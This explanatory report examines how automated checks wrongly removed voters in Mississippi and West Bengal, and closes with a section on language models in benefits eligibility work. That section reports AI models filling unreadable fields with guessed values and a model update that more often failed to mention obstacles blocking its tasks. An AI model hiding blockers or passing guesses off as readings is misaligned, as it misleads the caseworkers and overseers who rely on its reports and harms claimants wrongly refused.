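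The counties also corrected errors one at a time. A deputy clerk in Oktibbeha County, where Williams votes, said her office had corrected "a lot" of wrongful inactivations, many of them after voters discovered the mistake at the polls. The local reports describe no procedure for sending corrected addresses back to the state or for checking other voters for whom Experian had the same kind of wrong address.

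The state's published measures of success would not have revealed the errors either. In the summer of 2025 Watson said that the Experian review had found 200,000 voters for local officials to reassess, according to a news item on his campaign website. That count would look like progress even if many of the flags were wrong. Watson also pointed to the number of counties with more registered voters than voting-age residents, which fell from seven in early 2021 to three in February 2026. Wrongly inactivating an eligible voter improves that figure as much as inactivating someone who has left.

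After the March reports, Watson's office refused interviews and accused Mississippi Today of misrepresenting election officials. Mississippi Today replied that no one it quoted had complained of this, and that it had recordings of the conversations.

Experian says it has provided no services to Mississippi since early 2025, and Watson said after the election that the state now uses Interactive Data, a company that draws on all three credit bureaus. If Experian's date is right, the addresses that counties received in July 2025 were already months old, and anyone still using them the following summer was relying on data more than a year old. When it changed suppliers, the state kept the same rule for inactivating voters and the same single notice.

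### The surge before the general election

From July 2025 to the March 2026 primary, counties made at least 50,000 voters inactive because of conflicting addresses, by Mississippi Today's count. Experian's data was a key source for these decisions, but not the only one. Some of the 50,000 had certainly moved.

County practice varied widely. In Washington County, which made more than 2,000 voters inactive, election commissioners went beyond the required notice with flyers, emails, calls and home visits. DeSoto County, a suburb of Memphis, inactivated more voters than any other county before the general election, according to Votebeat's *In Mississippi, DeSoto County moved the most voters to inactive status* (2026). Its number of active voters fell 10%, from 130,625 in December 2025 to 117,588 in August 2026, according to the Mississippi Secretary of State's Office. In Alcorn and Forrest counties,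 the number changed by less than 1% over the same period. Suburban residents may move more often than rural ones, but a difference this large probably also reflects how officials in each county used the data.

| | Earlier figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive voters in the state | About 171,000 (November 2024) | 230,107 (October) |
| Affidavit ballots cast | 21,321 (November 2024) | 21,484 (November) |
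| Share of affidavit ballots accepted in Hinds County | 60% (November 2024) | 34% (November) |

Most of these figures come from the Associated Press report *Mississippi saw a spike in 'inactive' voters for the midterms* (Baker and Bates, 2026). Voting-rights groups cited in Mississippi Public Broadcasting's *Over 230K Mississippi voters marked inactive days before midterm elections* gave the count of 230,107, and Secretary of State Watson's office confirmed a total above 230,000. His spokesperson said that the total had built up over more than five years and that the state does not make anyone inactive solely because of Experian's data. But Watson attributed this year's rise to adding that data to the checks.

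Nobody knows how many of the inactivations were wrong. The total includes people who moved and people whom House Bill 1310 makes inactive because they have not voted for several years. The number of affidavit ballots gives some support to the state's side. If most of the 59,000 additional inactive voters had been living at their registered addresses, there would probably have been many more affidavit ballots than in 2024, but there were only 163 more. However, turnout was higher in 2024 because it was a presidential election, so the share of voters using these ballots rose. The count also leaves out people who did not come to the polls, gave up in the queue, or had their status corrected beforehand.

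### Which affidavit ballots failed

The state accepted 75% of the affidavit ballots, so it rejected about 5,400. The Democrat Scott Colom beat the sitting Republican senator, Cindy Hyde-Smith, by about 8,000 votes with 99% of ballots counted, so the rejected ballots could not have changed the winner.

Hinds County accepted 817 affidavit ballots and rejected 1,609 (Marion, 2026). The county includes Jackson, the state capital, and most of its residents are Black. Hinds accounted for about 11% of the state's affidavit ballots but about 30% of the rejections. Other counties accepted about 80% of theirs. If Hinds had accepted 60%, as it did in 2024, it would have counted about 640 more votes.

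Baker and Bates found no clear evidence connecting the credit data to this. Reviewers check whether the person was registered, came to the right polling place and met the identification rules (Stevenson (2026), in *Mississippi race could hinge on affidavit ballots*). Rejections for lack of photo identification have nothing to do with Experian. Neither do rejections because a poll worker forgot to initial the ballot, which Brandon Presley, a former Democratic candidate for governor, said was happening repeatedly (Shoaib and Radcliffe (2026), in *Mississippi Senate ballots rejected over poll worker errors*). In an address rejection, an inactive voter did not establish that she still lived in the precinct, and even that rejection may be correct if she had moved.

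Credit data can also indirectly cause someone to lose her vote. A voter whose name is in the poll book normally doesn't need an affidavit ballot, but she may need one if a wrong address puts her on the inactive list. If a poll worker then forgets the initials, her ballot will be rejected, and the official reason will list only the missing initials.

The state could separate these causes. A 2025 bill from the Mississippi Legislature requires registrars to run a free system where people can find out whether their affidavit ballot counted and, if not, why. Officials could total these reasons by county and compare the voters' names with the list of address inactivations. No such breakdown had appeared in the press by late November.

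### What an affidavit ballot can repair

A voter who discovers the error at the polling station can cast an affidavit ballot that day and have officials check her address afterwards, instead of having to get the error corrected before the polls close. In 2026 counties had until 13 November, ten days after the election, to certify their results. If she still lives in the county, voting also returns her to the active list.

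The voter still has to come on election day, go to her own precinct, complete the papers properly and wait. Watson said cleaner rolls were worth the "extra few minutes". Hausmann reports in *Mississippi made thousands of valid voters inactive ahead of critical Senate race* that Clint Lowery, a Harrison County voter who had left work early, waited an hour and a quarter for an affidavit ballot and spent more than three hours at the polling place. Mikel Bolden, executive director of the state Democratic Party, which helped run the March primary, said some frustrated voters had gone home without voting.

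The acceptance rate omits voters who leave without casting a ballot. Suppose that 100 wrongly inactivated voters come to the polls, 20 leave when they hear about the extra steps, and officials accept 90% of the remaining 80 ballots. The official rate is 90%, but only 72 of the 100 voted successfully. A case like Minor's is even harder to count, because he completed the papers and left expecting to receive his ballot by mail.

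State law also lets officials remove an inactive voter from the rolls if she does not vote in the next two federal general elections, which are those of 2026 and 2028 for someone wrongly inactivated in August 2025. Federal law bans systematic removals in the last 90 days before an election, but that ban applies to removal from the rolls, so it does not obviously help a registered voter who has lost only her place in the regular poll book.

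### The secretary of state's defence

Watson's best argument is that the old source, Postal Service records, missed people who moved without reporting it. They stay on the roll at their old addresses, and loan and rent records can reveal some of them. Supporters of the law say these outdated entries invite fraud. Watson thinks a mistaken inactivation does the voter little harm because the error is caught when the voter casts an affidavit ballot.

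Watson has also insisted that checking the data was the counties' job, saying on a radio programme after the election, "I cannot make an election commissioner do his or her job" (Nguyen and Nissenbaum, 2026, *Mississippi's outlier election laws face new scrutiny after tight U.S. Senate race*). The law leaves the decision to the commissioners, and Lafayette's used their judgement. But Watson's office chose the data, called it reliable and was responsible for training the people who used it. Commissioners who had heard only that the data was reliable had less reason to look for errors than those who had read the contract.

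Harrison (2026) reported on 13 November, in *Michael Watson Asks Whether He Should Sue Experian Over Voter Roll Issues*, that Watson had posted on social media about possibly suing the company, then deleted the post. Experian would presumably defend itself first by citing the disclaimers that his office signed.

Most of the pressure after the election was political. The Legislative Black Caucus called for an investigation, and Cheikh Taylor, a state representative who chairs the state Democratic Party, planned a bill to let voters confirm their details before their status changed. Jeremy England, a Republican state senator, said a bill making the use of credit data more transparent could win Republican support.

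### Asking the voter first

West Virginia, Montana and Maryland have also used Experian's data. Officials there write to the voter first and make her inactive only if she does not reply in time (30 days in West Virginia and Montana). Mississippi makes voters inactive when it sends the notice. This is unusual, though Iowa and Louisiana also make voters inactive immediately, according to Alcorn.

Asking first would not have been enough to protect Minor, because the result also depends on the address to which officials send the letter.

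| | Letter to the Experian address | Letter to the registered address |
|---|---|---|
| **Inactive at once** | Minor never hears and finds out at the polls, as he did | Minor hears in August and has seven months to restore his status |
| **Inactive after 30 days without a reply** | Minor never hears, and becomes inactive in September | Minor replies and stays active |

Lafayette County's officials said they would consider writing to the registered address as well. This would cost less than any other change and would not require a new law or better data. But the voter would still have to correct the mistake (see the top right-hand cell of the table), and a busy person may put the letter aside.

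Whether Mississippi's procedure breaks federal law is unsettled. According to Alcorn, the Justice Department's guidance does not allow a state to cancel a registration immediately on the basis of third-party information, but the state may use that information to send a confirmation card. The guidance also says that states *may* wait for the voter's reply before making her inactive, not that they must. Mississippi can therefore argue that it cancels nothing at this stage. Ben Hovland, a Democrat and former chairman of the Election Assistance Commission, told Nguyen and Nissenbaum that the practice seemed to create "second-class voters" and that he expected a court to decide the question eventually.

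A legal challenge might also concern race, because federal law requires states to maintain their voter rolls without discrimination. The commission's 2025 study found that Experian's data was more likely to suggest new addresses in counties with more voters from some minority groups, including Black and Native American voters. The finding does not show that the suggested addresses were wrong more often in those counties, which nobody seems to have measured.

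### Louisiana's 67,000 inactive voters

On the evening of Monday 5 October 2026, four weeks before the election, a mistake during routine maintenance in Louisiana made about 67,000 voters inactive. That is more than Mississippi's inactive list grew in two years. The secretary of state's office said its staff identified the problem immediately and expected to restore the voters by Wednesday, according to Raw Story's *'Human error' blamed after tens of thousands of red state voters suddenly marked inactive* (2026). Courtney Price, who had lived at the same address for more than ten years, noticed her changed status online that evening and wrote to her local registrar.

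The state office that made the error could also undo it. All 67,000 changes happened at once and had the same cause, and the voters had been active before, so the office could return each record to its previous state without deciding where anyone lived. In Mississippi, 82 counties made their changes over many months, and the mistaken changes were mixed with correct ones, so restoring everyone would also have reactivated voters who had moved.

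Louisiana's ordinary rules gave it no special protection, since it too makes voters inactive as soon as it believes they have moved, and it has used Experian's data. The staff who spotted 67,000 changes in an evening probably would not have noticed if that data had placed a single voter in the wrong town.

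## Software flags on the voter roll of West Bengal, 2025–2026

In December 2025, software run by the Election Commission of India flagged 13.1 million voters in the state of West Bengal, about one in six, because their details did not fit a voter roll from 2002. Judicial officers later found about 2.7 million people ineligible, and nearly all of them missed the state election in April 2026. Mississippi's credit-bureau data had put voters at the wrong address, while the doubtful data in West Bengal were names, ages and family ties that computers had read from old paper lists in Bengali. Officials acknowledged errors in this reading two days after they began summoning voters. Early discovery helped little, because officials could not correct errors nearly as fast as they had been made.

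### From a paper roll to a flag

In 2025 the Commission, which runs India's elections, began a *Special Intensive Revision*, in which every voter has to register again. It reached West Bengal and eleven other states and territories that autumn. Voters there did not have to submit documents if they could trace themselves or a relative to the roll from the previous such revision, which in West Bengal dated from 2002. Officials called this link *mapping*.

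The Commission published no manual for the software that checked the links. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, worked out the process by interviewing officials, attending a training session and watching the software run on officials' phones. Booth-level officers, each responsible for the voters of one polling station, went from house to house, noted which relative a voter claimed and typed the details into an app. The Commission had meanwhile digitised the 2002 paper rolls, and its software converted the Bengali text into English. Days before officials finished collecting the forms, the Commission switched on a program that compared the two sets of records. According to The Reporters' Collective, it flagged a voter if:

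- more than six voters had linked themselves to the same ancestor
- the gap in age between the voter and a parent was under 15 or over 45 years
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older than the voter
- the relative's name did not match the entry on the old roll
- the voter's recorded gender did not fit the name.

Officials in Uttar Pradesh described other limits, 18 to 45 years for a parent and more than 50 for a grandparent. The Commission called each flag a "logical discrepancy", but a father can be 46 when his daughter is born, and a grandmother can have seven descendants on the roll.

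The name rule depended on software that converted names from Bengali letters to English ones. The Reporters' Collective gives the example of Xalxo, a surname in the Oraon tribal community. The Bengali spelling follows the sound of the name, and the software converted it to "Khalkho", but most of the community writes "Xalxo" in English. The two spellings share only three letters, so the program treated them as different names, though a neighbour would have recognised them as the same. The program also flagged common short forms, such as "Md" for Mohammed and "Sk" for Sheikh. Comparing both names in Bengali letters would have avoided the Xalxo error, but not the errors with short forms.

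Other errors arose earlier, when the Commission turned the paper rolls into data. On 27 December officials began summoning voters who had no link to the 2002 roll. On 29 December the office of the state's chief electoral officer wrote to district officials about "sporadic errors in conversion of the 2002 electoral rolls into CSV", a simple table format. A booth-level officer who found a summoned voter on the paper roll could tell the voter not to come. The letter covered only voters with no link, but the Commission also used the converted roll to find logical discrepancies.

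Nobody outside the Commission knows how often the computer misread an entry, and a senior official said that the Commission did not know either. He could not tell whether the digitisation was 95% or 60% accurate. About 67.6 million voters on the draft roll were linked to the 2002 roll. If he meant the share of entries read correctly, then even at 95% the computer would have misread the entries for about 3.4 million of these voters.

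The Commission had reason to be careful with such flags. In November 2025 it told the Supreme Court that another of its programs, which looked for duplicate voters, varied in accuracy and had wrongly flagged large numbers of people as suspected duplicates. Eight days later it started using that program again.

### From 13.1 million flags to 2.7 million removals

The counts below come from The Reporters' Collective, from National Herald's *Has the ECI done enough?* and from The Wire, an Indian news site.

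| Stage | Voters | Who or what selected them |
|---|---|---|
| Roll before the revision | 76.6 million | |
| Left off the draft roll, December 2025 | About 5.8 million | Officials, as absent, moved, dead or duplicate |
| On the draft roll without a link to 2002 | 3.2 million | Officials and software |
| Flagged for logical discrepancies, mid-December | 13.1 million | Software |
| Still flagged, 2 January 2026 | 9.5 million | Software, after unexplained changes |
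| Summonses prepared by 24 January | Over 15 million | Software, with officers' signatures |
| Under adjudication, 28 February | About 6 million | Cases still open when the final roll appeared |
| Ineligible, by early April | About 2.7 million | Judicial officers |

The total of about nine million deletions therefore combines two very different groups. Most of these people were removed because officials recorded them as dead, absent or moved, and the name-matching program played no part in those deletions. The Commission has accused its critics of conflating the two groups, and on this point it is right.

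The middle rows are harder to follow. The Commission never explained how it had cleared 3.6 million flags by 2 January. If it had then summoned everyone still flagged and everyone without a link, it would have prepared 12.7 million summonses, not 15 million. Either the number of flags rose again or some people received more than one summons. Officials told The Reporters' Collective that the Commission kept adding criteria during the work.

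Between the draft roll and the election, officials and judicial officers removed roughly 3.3 million people. Even if every removal was correct, about four in five of the people the Commission summoned were entitled to vote.

The software flagged voters but did not remove them. Judicial officers brought in by the Supreme Court decided the open cases, and found 55% of the six million people eligible and 45% ineligible. The flags still determined whose right to vote came into question, and on what ground. Md Nehal Uddin Anwer, an accountant in Kolkata, received a notice that his father's name did not match the 2002 roll. The Wire reports that he went to his hearing and produced his father's 2002 entry, including the serial number. He still lost his registration on 27 March. His father had been on the roll in the Taltola constituency, while Anwer's constituency is Entally. India's Delimitation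 Commission redrew and renumbered the state's constituencies in a revision dated 2008, and The Wire suspects that the matching method could not handle the change. Without a reasoned decision, it is impossible to tell whether the officer rejected Anwer's evidence or never saw it.

### Seven seconds a signature

A registration officer, the official in charge of a constituency's roll, had to sign each summons. One officer in Kolkata told The Reporters' Collective that his office was signing about 4,000 a day. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves 7.2 seconds for each summons. He had a few deputies, and if four people shared the work equally, each summons got about 29 seconds, enough to read the name and the reason but not to look up an entry on the paper roll.

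The Commission told the Supreme Court that it did not generate notices automatically and that the officers signed them "after application of mind". A senior official in the state electoral office said that whether the actual practice could be called an application of mind was "a question of degree, I suppose". He said that an officer would open the Commission's software, see how many notices it had generated for one part of the constituency, and give the command to print them all.

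These accounts come from a handful of officials who spoke anonymously, but the published totals are consistent with them. Officers issued over 15 million summonses across 294 constituencies, or about 51,000 in each. If they signed them all between 27 December and 24 January, they signed an average of 1,800 a day in each constituency. An officer working alone for eight hours a day would have had to sign one every 16 seconds. A person did approve each summons, as the Commission said, but it is hard to see how that person could have judged each case at that pace.

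Officers also had little reason to drop a flag. They did not necessarily trust the software, although experiments show that people tend to accept automated advice too readily. One booth-level officer thought that half the people summoned in his area did not need to come. Another said he had delivered every notice, even for a difference of one syllable, because "I will not risk it." If he dropped a flag and the voter turned out to be ineligible, he would be responsible for the mistake. An unnecessary summons did him no harm, even though the voter lost a day in a queue.

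The later decisions were quick too. By 31 March judicial officers had cleared 4.74 million cases and were deciding nearly 200,000 a day, according to Verdictum's *Apex Court Sets Up 19 Appellate Tribunals For Voter Revision*. Spending ten minutes on each case at that pace would have required about 4,200 officers working eight hours a day.

### Who the flags fell on

The Commission did not publish the flags by religion or community. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, digitised the rolls of six constituencies, with 1.28 million voters, and classified the voters by name. The table below shows the figures it published for four of the constituencies and the total for all six.

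| Constituency | Muslim share of voters | Muslims under adjudication | Hindus under adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samserganj | 82% | 55.1% | 2.3% |
| Mothabari | 69.5% | 54.2% | 3.0% |
| Manikchak | 49.4% | 50.6% | 1.2% |
| Baharampur | 26.9% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| All six | 51.7% | 42.2% | 3.5% |

Alt News chose these constituencies, so they may not be typical, but the pattern also appears across the state. The Wire classified the surnames on the Commission's lists of people deleted after adjudication and found that 70.2% were Muslim names, while Muslims make up 23.6% of the electorate. On those figures, a Muslim voter was seven to eight times as likely as a non-Muslim voter to be deleted this way. Classifying people by surname produces some errors, but hardly enough to explain a gap of that size.

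According to the Commission, as reported by Alt News, software flagged voters for inconsistent spellings, fathers' names and transliterations, and applied the same criteria to everyone. Even if so, the criteria could affect some groups more than others. Short forms such as Md and Sk are common in Muslim names, and a limit of six descendants affects communities with larger families more. Districts bordering Bangladesh had few voters without a link to the 2002 roll, yet logical discrepancies were concentrated there, so the new rules seem to have shifted suspicion to those districts.

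Uniform rules do not easily explain why half of Muslim voters in Manikchak were under adjudication but only a ninth of those in Baharampur. The quality of the digitised rolls may have differed from place to place, or local officials may have closed more cases in one constituency than the other. The adjudication lists cannot show the cause, because they reflect both the software's flags and what officials did with them afterwards. Researchers would need the original flags and the rule that produced each one. Alt News says it does not claim to know anyone's intent.

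### Nineteen tribunals before the election

Voters whom the judicial officers rejected had 15 days to appeal. On 20 March the Commission set up 19 tribunals, each with a single retired judge, but they still had no premises on 2 April, according to Article 14's *Ahead of West Bengal Polls, 2 Million Voters Are Excluded*. Chatterjee's *Too little too late?* points out that the tribunals were due to start work on 4 April, two days before the rolls froze. The state voted on 23 and 29 April.

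The Supreme Court twice refused to let people vote while their appeals were pending. In early April it said that nobody could rush the appeals, and that an earlier link to the 2002 roll was not enough to restore someone to the current one (Shrivastava, 2026, *Appeals May Take Time, But Can't Order Interim Inclusion Of Deleted Voters*). It did let people vote if they won their appeals by 21 April, or by 27 April for the second day of voting (Supreme Court Observer, *SC invokes Art 142 to include voters in electoral roll*).

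The Court's caution had some justification, because a judicial officer had found each of these people ineligible and a vote cannot be withdrawn once it is in the ballot box. But wrongly stopping someone from voting is just as permanent. Mississippi avoids choosing between these risks by using affidavit ballots, which officials set aside until they have checked them. In West Bengal, that would have meant holding back up to 2.7 million ballots for tribunals that could not have decided on them for years.

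Between 1,400 and 1,600 people got their names back in time, or roughly one for every 1,800 people the judicial officers had rejected. The Wire reports about 1,400 and Deccan Herald more than 1,500. Excluded voters eventually filed 2.2 million appeals. To decide them all between 4 and 27 April, each tribunal would have had to settle about 5,000 a day.

Prominent people had other routes to reinstatement. Mohtab Sheikh, a parliamentary party's candidate for the state assembly, could not file his nomination because he was under adjudication. After he went to the Supreme Court, a tribunal found an inconsistency in his father's details but no valid reason to exclude him, and ordered his reinstatement. Sahidullah Munshi, a retired judge of the state's high court, got his name back after press coverage.

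Firoza Bibi, a domestic worker in Kolkata who cannot read or write, has waited since 6 April for a decision on her appeal. She has voted since the late 1980s. Her voter card spells her first name "Firoja", while her other papers spell it "Firoza", which The Wire thinks is the likely reason for her removal from the roll. Her appeal says she never received any reasons for it.

Derek O'Brien, an MP for the Trinamool Congress, which lost the election, asked the Supreme Court to order fresh polls in 31 constituencies. According to Roy, in *SIR did not affect electoral results*, the Commission replied that only an election petition can overturn a result. It named four seats where fewer people had lost their registrations after adjudication than the party's losing margin, and said that the party had won 21 seats where the number exceeded its winning margin. These figures weaken the claim that the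 deletions worked against one party, but they also show that the deletions were large enough to affect the result in at least 21 seats. Nobody knows how many of the people removed were eligible or how they would have voted.

### What the 91% success rate measures

By 7 August the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals, and in 75,443 of them, or 91%, the voter ended up on the roll, according to Bar and Bench's *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far*. The Wire gives good reasons not to conclude from this that 91% of all the exclusions were wrong.

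The tribunals did not draw their cases at random. They may have started with simple files, or with people who could pay a lawyer. The 91% also mixes two kinds of result, because the state's figures combine appeals by excluded voters with appeals against including someone. A person who stayed on the roll after an objection therefore counts as "included", as does a person who got back on.

Outcomes also varied by district. In North 24 Parganas, the tribunals had decided 277 cases without confirming any exclusions. In Birbhum, they had put 173 people on the roll and kept 1,091 off it. The rate also changed over time. It was 61% in an earlier count of 6,581 decisions (Outlook's *West Bengal Voter List Appeals*), and in July a lawyer told the Supreme Court that it was 70%. Those first 6,581 cases made up 8% of all decisions by August but about a third of the exclusions.

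If the tribunals allowed the 2.2 million appeals from excluded voters at the statewide rate, they would restore two million people. At the earlier rate of 61% they would restore about 1.4 million, and at Birbhum's rate only 300,000. Their record shows that wrongful exclusions were common among the cases they reached. Deciding a random sample of a few thousand pending appeals first would give a much better estimate for the rest than the 82,782 decisions do.

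### A backlog of years

Excluded voters had filed 2,221,118 appeals, or 58%, by the Commission's September count, which Roy reports, and the other 1,610,311 opposed someone's inclusion. This corrected the figures a lawyer gave the Supreme Court in August, that only about 700,000 of the pending appeals came from excluded voters and some 80% opposed an inclusion (Jain (2026), in *80% Appeals In Tribunals Challenge Voter Inclusion*). Officers of the state's chief electoral officer had filed appeals against inclusions, and the Commission said that they had never brought the matter to it (Roy, in *West Bengal SIR appeals against voter inclusions filed by State CEO's office*). A judicial officer had already decided in favour of the people they opposed, who had been entitled to vote in April.

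By 21 September the tribunals had decided 126,194 appeals. The table shows how long the rest would take.

| Appeals counted | Pending | Decisions a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at the average pace from 4 April to 7 August | 3.73 million | 662 | 15 years |
| All, at the pace from 7 August to 21 September | 3.71 million | 965 | 10½ years |
| Excluded voters only, at the later pace | At least 2.1 million | 965 | 6 years |

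Districts vary widely around the average. Murshidabad, a border district with about 748,000 appeals, had 487 decisions by 7 August and 595 by 21 September. At that rate of 108 decisions every 45 days, deciding the rest would take more than 800 years.

On 23 November the Supreme Court ordered the tribunals to hear excluded voters' appeals first and to postpone appeals against inclusion, which it said were not urgent. Roy reports in *Supreme Court orders priority hearing of appeals for inclusion in voters list* that the Court also told the Commission to add tribunals and find them better premises. The Court has said it wants every appeal decided before the 2029 parliamentary election. Deciding the excluded voters' appeals alone by then would take about 2,400 decisions a day, two and a half times the late-summer pace.

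The order also gives priority to voters in Kolkata, where municipal elections were due in December. More than 200,000 people there have allegedly lost their registrations, according to Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Directs EC To Increase Tribunals, Prioritise Voter Deletion Appeals*. At 965 decisions a day, their cases alone would take about seven months. Many appellants have had little news. An online system for checking an appeal's status opened only on 18 September, according to Hindustan Times' *In Bengal, voters await their fate* (2026).

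None of this helps people who did not appeal. At least 495,000 of the people whom judicial officers rejected filed no appeal, even assuming that every appeal from an excluded voter came from a different one of them. In the constituency of Lalgola, judicial officers rejected 55,420 people, and the tribunals received only 7,615 appeals of any kind. The 15-day period for appeals ended in the spring. In August officials told a newspaper that late appeals "might be allowed" on humanitarian grounds, and a petitioner has asked the Supreme Court to let people appeal at any stage.

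The state government has begun using the deletions to decide who receives welfare. A senior official said that people who had appealed would keep their benefits until the tribunals ruled, and that those who had not would receive nothing under any government scheme. Firoza Bibi appealed, but she has put off applying for a monthly 3,000-rupee payment for women until her name is back on the roll.

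## What changes when AI systems handle the records

The software in most of these cases followed fixed rules, such as dividing wages by 13, counting the days since a flight or comparing two spellings of a name. Public bodies are now adding AI systems, mainly *language models*, which learn to interpret and produce text by training on large amounts of it. A language model can interpret a creased payslip or a rambling letter, which older software did badly or not at all, but its errors can be harder to notice. How often this happens in benefits work is largely unknown, because most deployments are new and the published results mostly measure speed.

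### Where AI enters eligibility work

Reading documents is the most established use. In 2023 Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, tested a Google tool that checks the documents people upload with their applications. Covered California (2024) reported that the tool verified 84% of documents on average, and between 80% and 96% depending on the type. In April 2026 the marketplace extended it to 25 more types, including proof of income and residence. Verification now takes seconds instead of 72 hours to three weeks, according to Route Fifty's *California's health insurance marketplace further expands AI for document verification* (2026). Google Cloud's *Covered California Partners with Google Public Sector to Use AI* (2026) reports a 40% reduction in manual tasks. Faster verification prevents some harm, since a payslip that waits three weeks in a queue can miss a deadline.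 But these figures come from the marketplace and its supplier, and none of them measures how often the tool misreads documents.

The Medicaid work rule that takes effect nationwide on 1 January 2027 will bring AI into more offices. *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the 43 states that must apply the rule. Six planned to use AI (Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma), and 21 had not decided. Five of the six wanted AI to process documents and improve data matching, four to support staff, and three to deal directly with members. Two planned to use it to search medical claims for diagnosis codes that would exempt someone as too ill to work. Missouri also expects it to help answer enrolment questions, according to The Beacon (2026).

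These are plans, and early results will be scarce. Nebraska, Montana and Iowa all chose to start the work rule in 2026, but none of them is among the six. Arkansas, which is one of the six, planned a trial run from July 2026 in which it would tell people whether they met the rule but would not end anyone's coverage for failing it until January 2027. A trial run gives people time to find errors before they lose coverage, whether the errors come from AI or an ordinary program.

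Official sources are better evidence of what suppliers offer than of what states have bought. *Pledges from Medicaid Technology Companies to Support Community Engagement Implementation* (2026), from the federal Medicaid agency, CMS, lists discounted offers to states, including a Conduent AI tool that flags applications at risk of fraud, for $2 million a state. RedMane offers an AI coach for food-aid interviews at $2 million a year. CMS says it endorses none of the companies and has not determined that their products meet federal requirements.

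AI can also match records. *AI in Medicaid*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures, describes *entity resolution* software, which decides when two records concern the same person and could link applicants across Medicaid and food aid. A caseworker would then see a whole household on one screen, but a false match could affect both programs. DiJuana Davis lost her Medicaid when Tennessee's new system merged her family's record with another family's. With a shared profile, she could have lost her food aid at the same time.

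Some states have begun to offer chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. Advocates told Axios that they saw little evidence of safeguards (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). Other claimants will ask a general-purpose chatbot because, according to Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, waits on state phone lines routinely exceed an hour. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* found that such chatbots often risked giving wrong information confidently. If one of them wrongly assures a mother that she can ignore her renewal form, the agency's records will show only that she did not return it.

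The same research tested whether language models can turn written policy into program code, and found that they do better when the policy is simple. Language models may also eventually draft notices. The newest systems are AI *agents*, which carry out multi-step tasks in other software, such as opening a file, changing an address and closing the case. Three of the six states plan more automation behind the scenes, which could eventually include agents.

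### The same 200 people

An agency that compares a model with its staff will probably compare their accuracy. Suppose that each decides 10,000 claims from entitled people and wrongly refuses 200, so both are 98% accurate. The staff's wrongful refusals have unrelated causes, such as a typing error or a lost page, but the model's fall on everyone whose name takes one particular form, much as machine transliteration failed the Xalxo family name in West Bengal.

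The difference appears when the same people are considered again. Suppose that staff errors are random, so everyone has a 2% chance of one each time, and that all 200 people refused in the first round are reconsidered.

| | Staff | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in the first round | 200 | 200 |
| Of those 200, refused again at renewal | About 4 | 200 |
| Of those 200, refused again on appeal | About 4 | 200, if the agency uses the model there |

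Over four rounds in two years, the staff and the model would each make about 800 errors if the agency restored everyone between rounds. The staff's errors would fall on about 776 different people, nearly all of them once, while the model's would fall on the same 200 people four times each. Real staff errors are less random than this, because complicated households' cases go wrong more often and colleagues share the same training. In Illinois, officials had all misunderstood the Medicaid rule for testing households. But a second official might see a case differently, while an unchanged model will usually repeat its mistake.

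The model's errors are easier to find for anyone who looks for a pattern. In a random sample of 500 claims, an auditor would expect ten wrong refusals from either. If she only counts them, the two results look identical. If she lists the names, the model's ten all have the same form, and one repair would help all 200 people. Stewart points out that software makes identical decisions across thousands of cases and so leaves patterns that anyone with the data can check. In 2023 the American regulator for job discrimination obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup. The regulator had compared results across applicants and found that the company's hiring software filtered out people over 55, which no applicant could have shown from her own rejection.

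### Plausible values where a field should be blank

Older software that cannot read a field usually leaves it empty or rejects the document, so someone has to check it. A language model may instead fill the field with a plausible value. Under the work rule, for example, monthly earnings of $580 can replace proof of hours. A woman photographs a payslip for $640 in poor light, the first digit is illegible, and the model returns $540, so she fails the rule. Her caseworker sees an ordinary wage in the record, with nothing to indicate that the figure was a guess.

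Tests of general knowledge give some idea of how readily models guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, looks at the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of leaving open. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, the firm measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The test did not involve benefits casework, and a model may handle a blurred document differently from an obscure fact. Still, the wide gap suggests that an agency should test how a model handles illegible papers before choosing it.

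The usual measures of success could hide silent errors or even improve because of them. A tool that verifies 84% of 100,000 documents leaves 16,000 for staff. If a new version guessed at half of those 16,000, the verification rate would rise to 92% and the staff's workload would halve. A manager would see an improvement, although all 8,000 additional results were guesses.

If an AI tool only checks a payslip against the income the applicant has stated, a misreading will usually produce a mismatch, which staff can resolve. But if the tool copies the figure into an empty field, there is no second figure to reveal a misreading. NCSL's version of such a tool lets caseworkers easily open the source document to check the entry, which helps if they have time to do so.

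Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) summarises an article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, who would limit AI to the checks it does well. For example, AI could extract a fact from a scanned payslip, referring uncertain cases to staff, and approve clear cases automatically. An AI system that can only approve cannot wrongly exclude anyone by itself, but it leaves difficult cases to staff who may be overworked. Mello and Nagireddy consider it riskier to let AI judge "medical frailty", the exemption for people too ill to work, because the federal standard requires subjective judgement.

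The data behind that exemption also have a gap. State officials told Tolbert and colleagues that they would have no medical claims for new applicants, and probably none for new members at their first six-month renewal. A search for diagnosis codes would find nothing, whether the person was healthy or had cancer. HMRC made a similar mistake when its computer treated a missing record of a return flight as evidence that the person had moved abroad.

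### Updates, unfinished tasks and shared suppliers

The supplier of a language model can replace it while everything else in the agency's system stays the same. The software may then start deciding differently overnight without any change in the law, and the agency's last test will have been run on a model it no longer uses. In Australia, by contrast, the law changed and the software did not.

An update to an AI system can improve some behaviors and worsen others. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models scored about the same as the previous one on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls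 this "blocker deception". An agency that switched to the new version would have had fewer improper actions but more unreported obstacles, and an average score would have shown almost no change.

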